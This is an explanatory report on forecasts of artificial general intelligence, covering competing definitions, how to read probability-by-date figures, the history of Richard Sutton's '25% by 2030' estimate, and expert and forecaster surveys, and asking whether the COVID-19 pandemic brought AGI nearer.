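# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence from deep learning, and whether the COVID-19 pandemic sped up the race to build it

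## What does a forecast of AGI actually predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956. A forecast of its arrival usually pairs a probability with a date, such as a 10% chance by 2035 or even odds by 2045. To interpret a forecast, readers need to know what the forecaster counts as AGI and what they assume will happen in the meantime. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the disagreement about dates to differing definitions. It also finds that people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, often make very different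 forecasts.

### Deep learning in outline

Most of today's forecasts concern AI built by deep learning. Many earlier AI programs followed rules written by hand, so to make a machine recognise cats, a programmer had to specify what a cat looks like. In deep learning, the programmer writes a learning procedure, and the system learns the rest from examples.

The model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and every connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that processes images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these features during training, without programmers coding them in. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from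 the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes training as a loop. The network uses its weights to turn data into a guess ("this is a cat"). The training program scores the guess against the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that should make the next guess better. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. A language model guesses missing text, so the right answers are already in the text and nobody has to label them.

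Learning without labels matters for scale. Irpan (2020) had expected the cost of human labelling to hold the field back, and *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* gives progress in such learning as one reason for moving to earlier dates.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute makes it possible to train on more data and to use more weights, which can capture more abstract patterns. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep-learning era, while better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective every year. Together, these increase effective compute roughly twelvefold a year. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls quite regularly as compute and data grow, with each doubling of an input cutting the error by about the same fraction. They call these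 patterns scaling laws, but the patterns come from past results and may not continue. They also describe error at tasks such as predicting text, and Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how that error relates to general intelligence.

Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on a further training stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The resulting abilities are uneven. According to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics by October 2026, yet the best models could handle only software tasks that take humans up to about three hours if they had to succeed 80% of the time. A forecast of AGI therefore depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster requires it to do, and how reliably.

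### Four definitions

Irpan counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan chose this definition because it is based on what changes society most, regardless of how the system works. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

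The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, such as the "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research and development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

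*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave its expert panel the most detailed of the four definitions. The system must be commercially available. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

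| Source | Work covered | Human yardstick | Cost limit | Must be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | At least 95% of economically valuable work | Humans, level unstated | None | No |
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | Any human | Human cost | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research and development | The best researchers | A share of the company's computing power | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | Yes |

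A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI that runs a laboratory's entire research programme but is kept in house would count as a superhuman AI researcher. It would not be AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because nobody could buy it and it might be bad at other work, such as tax law. A commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at every desk job, but costs three times their wage, would meet the Institute's definition and fail Davidson's test because of its price. It would probably fail Irpan's test too, since economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as bricklaying and nursing. A system that does 95% of the world's paid work would be AGI by Irpan's definition, but it could still be so bad at choosing research experiments that AI companies would keep hiring researchers.

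Under the price conditions, a system could become AGI because chips got cheaper, without any change in what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises economic definitions in general for combining a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. It also gives what it considers their best defence, which is that they measure what society cares about. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves economic value aside and tests for the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% by that measure and GPT-5 scored 57%.

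The wording of a forecasting question can move the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Part of that gap presumably reflects the delay between a capability existing and the economy using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, its deployment in products and workplaces, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI could be much shorter.

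### Reading a probability by date

Irpan's forecast in 2020 was a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. These figures are cumulative: the chance by 2045 includes the chance by 2035, which leaves 40% for the ten years between. The year at which the running total reaches 50% is the median date. It is easy to mistake this for the year in which the forecaster expects AGI, but Irpan's numbers left plenty of room for 2036 or 2065. (In a survey, "median" may also mean the middle answer in a group of people, so a published date can be the middle of many individual medians.)

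An invented forecaster, writing at the start of 2027, shows how two very different-sounding headlines can come from one belief. Imagine 100 equally likely futures:

| Period | Futures in which AGI arrives | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 25 | 25% |
| 2031–2040 | 25 | 50% |
| 2041–2100 | 35 | 85% |
| After 2100, or never | 15 | – |

The same forecast can give a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median arrival date of 2040. AGI sounds imminent if a newspaper reports only the first figure and far off if it reports only the second, but both reports would be correct.

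Neither figure can be worked out from the other, but both depend on the yearly hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 25% chance over the four years from 2027 to 2030 implies a constant hazard of about 7% a year. If the hazard stayed at 7%, the median would fall in 2036. A hypothetical forecaster whose median is 2040 must therefore expect the hazard to drop to about 4% after 2030.

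80,000 Hours makes a serious argument for such a drop. It expects growth in compute and the research workforce to run into limits around 2030, so the yearly chance of a breakthrough will fall if AI isn't good enough to speed up its own development by then. Someone who finds this persuasive can give AGI a high probability of arriving in the next few years and still have a surprisingly late median date.

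A forecast that includes some probability of AGI never arriving has no average arrival date, which is one reason to quote medians, but it may not have a median either. Davidson's central estimate, made from the standpoint of the start of 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, with some weight on AGI being impossible. The cumulative probability stays below 50% this century and may never reach it.

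Other forecasts give a date that assumes AGI will arrive. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, and it reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. Shortening the survey's result to "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate that chance. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different panellists.

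Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also assume that nobody deliberately slows its development. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and 80,000 Hours gives its probabilities "absent a major pause". An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance of a slowdown, which requires a judgment about politics. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

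All of these numbers are rough. Irpan attributed the choice of particular years to gut feeling, and 80,000 Hours admits that its probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. The AI Futures Project notes that researchers in the 2023 survey answered quite differently when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability.

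### When, and by what method

A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2040 is separate from a forecast that deep learning will produce it. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts about the method and the date separately. Respondents could choose several research approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs. Cognitive science was chosen by 47.9% of them, artificial neural networks, the basis of deep learning, by 39.6%, and methods not yet known by 32.5%.

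Some forecasts don't specify how AGI would be built. Davidson worked mainly from the past success rate of ambitious research efforts and deliberately ignored how good current AI is. Forecasts that extend today's trends in compute, however, depend on the present approach continuing to work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if it stops working, the needs of whatever replaces it are so hard to predict that forecasts beyond that point become "quite vacuous".

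The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial disagreement over whether more compute and data, along with refinements of existing techniques, can bring AI to a broadly human level. People who doubt current methods do not always expect a late date. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that current language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, yet Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as expecting it to take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. His proposed alternative is also a neural network that learns from data, so doubting today's language models does not require doubting deep learning.

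The chance that deep learning produces AGI by a certain date is the chance that AGI arrives by that date, multiplied by the chance that deep learning is responsible if it does. For 2030, the second factor should be close to one, since an entirely new method would have very little time to mature. 80,000 Hours estimates that advances as basic as deep learning occur about once a decade. For 2100, the second factor is highly uncertain.

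These distinctions make two common claims easier to test. The first is that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, an estimate the computer scientist Richard Sutton has given. Its meaning depends on how AGI is defined, when Sutton made the estimate, and how much probability goes to later years. The second is that the COVID-19 pandemic brought AGI nearer. Testing this means comparing the actual curve with the one for a world without the pandemic, which nobody can observe. For the invented forecaster above, an event that brought every date forward by one year would have raised the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from about 19% to 25%. A pandemic that only led businesses to buy more of the AI already on the market would have sped up deployment without changing the curve, unless the extra money or attention went into building more capable models.

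## Where does the claim of a 25% chance by 2030 come from?

The estimate goes back to a talk that Richard Sutton gave at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, helped found the study of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In his slides, titled *Creating Human-level AI*, he wrote that no one knows when people will first build human-level AI, but offered "an educated guess" of a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it will never happen.

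The slides are undated, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) puts Sutton's talk on the morning of 3 January 2015. Sutton (2015) also listed the talk in *AITF Annual Report 2015* among his research group's work for the year to 31 March.

Sutton defined the event as people understanding the principles of intelligence well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as themselves. Unlike the definitions in the previous section, this one requires the builders to understand what they have built. Taken literally, it would exclude a system that could do all human work if nobody could explain how.

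Sutton thought human-level AI was clearly possible, but he gave a 10% chance that it would never be built, mainly because humanity might destroy itself first. If people do build it, his figures imply a 28% chance that they do so by 2030 and a 56% chance by 2040.

### How the figure spread

In *The Future of AI*, the abstract for a lecture in Vancouver, Sutton (2016) wrote that superintelligent machines were "not imminent" but might well arrive within our lifetimes. The AI news site Synced reviewed a talk he gave in Toronto that October in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning* (2017), which reported his probabilities as 25% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 10% never. The 40% is probably the reviewer's mistake, since Sutton gave 50% both before and afterwards, but he may have lowered the figure for a while.

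Berruti, Nel and Whiteman (2020) brought the estimate to a business audience with *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, which the consultancy McKinsey published that April. They began with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who did not expect AGI until 2300. They then wrote that many researchers saw at least a chance of human-level AI within the next decade, and quoted Sutton's 25%, 50% and 10% from "a 2017 talk". Sutton was the only researcher they quoted for that view. They advised executives that even a small probability justified paying attention.

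The quotation is worded much like Synced's summary of the Toronto talk, so Sutton had probably been reusing the same slide. The primer came out in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and its readers could not have known that the estimate was already five years old. They might have taken it for a judgment made during the pandemic.

In March 2025 Sutton and Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* reported that Sutton saw a one in four chance of someone creating human-like intelligence by 2030 and a 50/50 chance by 2040, as computing power gets cheaper. The article did not mention a chance that it would never happen. Later that year he called human-like AI "inevitable", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. If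 he meant that strictly, he had dropped his earlier 10% chance of it never happening.

### Sutton's reasons

Sutton gave two short arguments that human-level AI will eventually arrive. The first was that if people are biological machines, researchers will in time work out how they function and then improve on the design, using materials and technology that evolution never had. The second was that every step towards human-level AI brings rewards, and too many independent people and organisations are pursuing them for anyone to forbid the work. These arguments support the 90% chance that human-level AI will ever arrive, but they give almost no evidence about whether it will arrive by 2030, because both could be right even if it is 200 years away.

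The dates depend on computing power. Sutton showed a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold between 2015 and 2030, and another hundredfold by 2040. Synced reported that in the Toronto talk, Sutton credited better hardware with at least half of AI's progress.

Cheaper computing helps only if researchers have methods that can use it. Sutton gave four cases in which they had expected human ideas to be the key and had turned out to be wrong:

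- In chess, IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 through large, efficient searches of possible moves.
- In the board game Go, programs improved quickly from 2006 by sampling huge numbers of possible continuations.
- In language processing, statistical learning from large collections of text began to replace hand-written rules around 1988.
- In object recognition, deep learning took over from 2012, with large data sets and long training.

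He concluded that researchers should design only general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. In his reading of AI's history, building in human insight is more appealing in the short run, but general methods work better in the long run. Sutton later made the same argument in "The Bitter Lesson", a widely read 2019 essay.

This is a good reason to expect progress to continue as computing gets cheaper, but it doesn't give a probability for a particular year. The slides contain no estimate of how much computing human-level AI needs, and no calculation leading to 25%. In a 2025 keynote, according to a summary by the blogger galtay, Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck. The trend in computing prices can't be used to predict when somebody will find better algorithms.

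### The Go projection

Sutton's slides also include a chart of the best Go programs, whose strength had risen steadily since the mid-2000s. He extended the line to project that a computer would become world champion in 2025.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three games to none. Sutton had allowed about ten years, but DeepMind needed only 14 months or a little over two years, depending on which match counts. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

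The chart tracked programs that relied mainly on sampled search, so its trend line did not predict how well AlphaGo would play by combining search with deep neural networks. Little in AlphaGo was new in principle. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of a 1990s backgammon program, with an added innovation in the search, but that he was still surprised by how well it worked.

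Sutton's dates for human-level AI are not necessarily too late as well. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a ladder of ranks for plotting progress, and general intelligence has none of these. Another of his forecasts was too early. In October 2016, as Synced reported, Sutton expected the most important advance in machine learning over the next 12 months to be learning at scale from ordinary experience, through interaction with the world and without labelled data. Language models have since learned at scale without labels, but from text. In 2026 Sutton was still working on how to make machines learn from interaction.

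### What the estimate implies now

A 25% chance over 15 years is a much weaker claim than a 25% chance over three. If the forecast starts in January 2015 and "by 2030" means before January 2030, it covers 15 years. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, (1 − *h*)<sup>15</sup> = 0.75, so *h* is about 1.9%.

Sutton gave another 25 percentage points to the 2030s. On his figures, there is a 75% chance that human-level AI will not arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, the chance that it arrives in the following decade is 25 out of 75, or 33%, which is about 4% a year. A yearly chance that rises over time fits an argument based on ever cheaper computing.

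The table compares the 2015 forecast with the one Sutton gave in March 2025. The two middle rows show what the 2015 forecast would have implied at later dates, given only that human-level AI had not arrived by then.

| Forecast | Chance before 2030 | Yearly hazard before 2030 | Yearly hazard in the 2030s | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, as Sutton gave it | 25% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 50% |
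| 2015 forecast, carried to March 2025 | 9% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 39% |
| 2015 forecast, carried to January 2027 | 6% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 37% |
| March 2025, as Sutton gave it | 25% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 50% |

Sutton repeated the 25% figure in March 2025, with less than five years to go, which implied a yearly hazard about three times as high as in 2015, assuming the hazard is constant. If it instead rose linearly from zero in 2015, the original forecast would have left a 14% chance for the period after March 2025 and about 10% for 2027 to 2029. The hazard implied in 2025 would then be nearly twice the original one.

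Either way, the same words amounted to a stronger claim in 2025. Sutton may have become more confident about the near term, with good reason after ten years of rapid progress. But the 2025 figures also imply that the hazard falls after 2030, from nearly 6% a year to 4%, whereas cheaper computing would suggest a rise. 80,000 Hours expects a fall because of limits on compute and researchers, but Sutton did not make that argument. It seems more likely that he was repeating round numbers he had settled on years earlier.

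Anyone who quotes "25% by 2030" as a current estimate at the end of 2026 is claiming about a 9% chance each year for the next three years, nearly five times the annual chance in the original forecast (the 7% in the previous section counted 2030 itself). The higher figure could be right, but a slide from 2015 is not evidence for it. If 2030 arrives without human-level AI, that won't prove Sutton's forecast wrong, because he gave that outcome a 75% chance.

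The estimate doesn't help judge the pandemic's effect either. Sutton gave the same figure five years before the pandemic and five years after it began. Even if the higher yearly chance implied by his 2025 figure reflects a real change of mind, his figures can't separate the pandemic's effect from that of AlphaGo, large language models and a great deal of investment, which also came in those years.

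### Why it is no endorsement of language models

Sutton made the estimate before large language models existed, and it covers human-level AI built by any method. He has since argued that language models are the wrong route. He held part of this objection before the models existed, as he doubted in 2016, according to Synced, that learning from human-labelled examples would scale far.

Sutton gave Patel a fuller argument, which starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system with a goal can find out whether it acted well. For example, a chess program wins or loses, and a squirrel gets the nut or doesn't. A language model learns from text to produce what a person would say next. In Sutton's view, this imitates people, who have a model of the world, but doesn't give the language model one of its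 own, because it doesn't learn what would happen if it acted. He also argues that it has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong.

The other half of the argument is that a model learns nothing lasting after training. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model does not adjust its weights. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is far too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. New employees, for example, become useful by learning how their particular company works and what its clients like, and no training set could have contained all of that.

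Patel's main reply was that language models can be a starting point for learning from experience. Trial and error teaches very little until a trial succeeds. A network with random weights would almost never produce the proof of a hard theorem, but a language model gets some proofs right, and further training can reinforce whatever worked. By the time of the interview, models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

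Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of known rules can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This is a fair limit on what the Olympiad result shows, and it applies equally to the open problems that AI has solved since.

Sutton was less convincing on why that learning could not start from a language model. He conceded that starting from human knowledge is not harmful in principle. But he argued that in practice, researchers who do so get locked into their approach and lose to those with more scalable methods, though he admitted that he was speculating about the reason. Go gives his argument some support, because the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without them. But AlphaGo had already beaten the champion by then, and a forecast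 of when AGI first arrives should include any method that gets there, even if a better one later overtakes it.

So Sutton's 25% mostly reflects his hopes for a different kind of system. Someone who shares those hopes but also thinks language models have a real chance should arrive at a higher figure, while anyone who doubts his research programme has little reason to use the number.

### Sutton's position in 2026

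In *The future of AI*, the abstract for a 2026 talk, Sutton still held that the AI of the future will learn from experience, which he expects to be much more powerful than learning from human data. He had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build such systems. He discussed it that year in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He praised language models as an amazing scientific breakthrough, but thought that fluent language amounted to only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He complained that "the weights never change" once a model is in use.

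There are already partial exceptions. Javed acknowledged that the coding-tool company Cursor updates some of its models with data from many users. He counted this as continual learning but thought it inefficient, because an individual user cannot teach the model something specific. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by letting each weight learn at its own speed, with most barely changing, and by continually adding new units with random weights so that the network keeps its ability to learn.

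Javed took a middle position on the question that divided Sutton and Patel. He had no objection to developers training a model on as much data as they like before release, provided it keeps learning afterwards. But he thought they would need to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the new algorithms to an existing one, because the algorithms have to learn how fast each weight should change while the model is acquiring its knowledge. If that is correct, today's models could not become the systems Sutton wants, although much of the data and hardware behind them would still be useful. Sutton and Javed are both still working within deep learning.

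Their timetable makes a 25% chance by 2030 look optimistic for this route. Sutton hoped to achieve much better continual deep learning in "the next couple years". That is the second of 12 steps in a research plan he and two colleagues published in 2022, though he thinks it may be the most important because it makes the others possible. If the steps come in order, ten would remain, with perhaps two years left before 2030. The company's longer-term target is a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning while using only 20 watts. Javed thought this could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms, which means 2031 at the earliest, though a less efficient version could come sooner.

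## What do experts and practised forecasters expect?

Sutton's 25% is one researcher's opinion. Pollsters have asked similar questions of thousands of machine-learning researchers, as well as economists, practised forecasters, staff at an AI company and the American public. The dates in their results range from 2030 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions' wording.

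### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has several times run nearly the same survey of people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In the first round, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 authors and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second round ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and drew 738 replies. For the third, in October 2023, the team expanded from two venues to six and offered participants $50. A preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

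The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022, and a 10% chance by 2027.

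To get these dates, the researchers took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, but individual answers varied widely. An average 10% chance by 2027 could mean that every respondent gave 10%, or that one in ten was certain and the rest thought it impossible. The actual answers lay somewhere between these extremes.

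A straight line between the two published points gives about a 16% chance by 2030. Most of that probability was for the years through 2026, which is nearly over, and no such machine exists. That leaves roughly 7%, close to the 6% left from Sutton's 2015 forecast.

By the summer of 2022 the pandemic was more than two years old, yet researchers expected high-level machine intelligence only one year sooner than they had in 2016. Their forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. The 13-year jump towards earlier dates came in the next 14 months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. So if the pandemic was bringing AGI nearer, researchers had not noticed by 2022. This is only weak evidence against the claim that COVID-19 sped up the race to build AGI, because extra money or computing power can take years to produce a better model.

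In 2023 the team also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding or progress in algorithms. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. They thought all five had contributed substantially.

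### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A smaller random group of 774 people in the 2023 survey forecast when the "full automation of labour" would be reached, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers again asked about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, hence the 69-year gap mentioned earlier.

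Taken literally, these two dates are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap between the dates exceeded 60 years in all three rounds, not just in 2023.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have led them to take the obstacles more seriously than they did when thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have forecast adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions. The question about tasks was also the only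 one that told them to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

As another way to estimate the date, the survey team asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that progress forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and 93 years, or 2116, for full automation. This makes the full-automation date look like the outlier, although reaching human level in one area of AI is much easier than doing all human work.

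Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so the researchers weighted them equally. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

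Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large cast doubt on the forecasts' accuracy, but they note that an average of many noisy guesses can still be quite good. Averaging helps when errors differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that a question's wording causes in everyone who reads it.

The low response rate is probably a smaller problem. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than other respondents, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. These checks make it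 unlikely that people who replied and people who didn't hold very different views, but smaller differences are possible.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026. The latest published answers are therefore three years old and predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning in today's leading models.

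### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. The panel's experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on world events. The survey on AGI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's summary of the results does not give a response rate.

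As noted earlier, AGI was defined as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the human cost. A footnote to the results instead describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Panellists who had that version in mind would have been forecasting a higher level of ability.

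The forecasts are for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, which could easily be some years after it is built, especially if they argue about whether it has mastered every desk job. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median forecast date is 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic, in a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, objected to how it had presented another question about what panellists would say.

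The experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, again assuming that it comes before 2100. The 20% chance that it doesn't reduces the overall figure to 20% by 2039. If the yearly hazard is constant, it is about 1.6%, which gives a 7% chance by the end of 2030. Quoting 25% by 2030 as the view of experts therefore far overstates this panel's forecast, at least under its demanding definition.

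Experts and superforecasters have different strengths, yet their medians are only three years apart. Their agreement would be more reassuring if either group had a track record of predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has one, which makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good. The medians also hide wide differences. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

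### Deep learning on Metaculus

Barnett (2020) opened the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on 7 June 2020 on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. In November 2025, the combined estimate from 274 forecasters was a 95% chance that it will be. On a related question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that copying a human brain in software would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

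The 95% is the chance that an AGI, if somebody builds one, will come from deep learning. It doesn't include a date, and the question stays open until the end of 2099. Multiplying it by the roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 38% chance of AGI from deep learning by then, if the two groups mean the same thing by AGI.

The forecast also does not imply confidence in today's language models, since the alternatives that Sutton and LeCun favour would presumably count as deep learning too. The question opened in the first months of the pandemic, but it was not about whether AGI was coming sooner.

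### People inside the AI companies

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

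These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities that the staff gave. The question also wasn't about AGI. A system might make one great discovery in chemistry and still be a poor accountant, so a person could agree with the 91% of staff and also accept the panel's date of 2050.

More than half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work. Only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. Part of this gap must come from differences in their jobs, since Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers, while many American workers drive, build or care for people. The question about discoveries is a fairer comparison because both groups were judging the same event.

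The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, the researchers think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. That seems plausible, because among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the adults said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

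Senior figures at these companies have often suggested that AGI is near, though they have not always given a date. In a paper on AGI safety in April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind called it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They focused on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A person could honestly call this timing plausible whether they thought the chance was 10% or 60%.

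In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Automating AI research is similar to the milestone that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, but it is a much narrower achievement than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

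People in these positions see unreleased models and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. They also need to attract investors, recruits and customers, which is easier if AGI seems close, and many of them presumably own shares in their companies.

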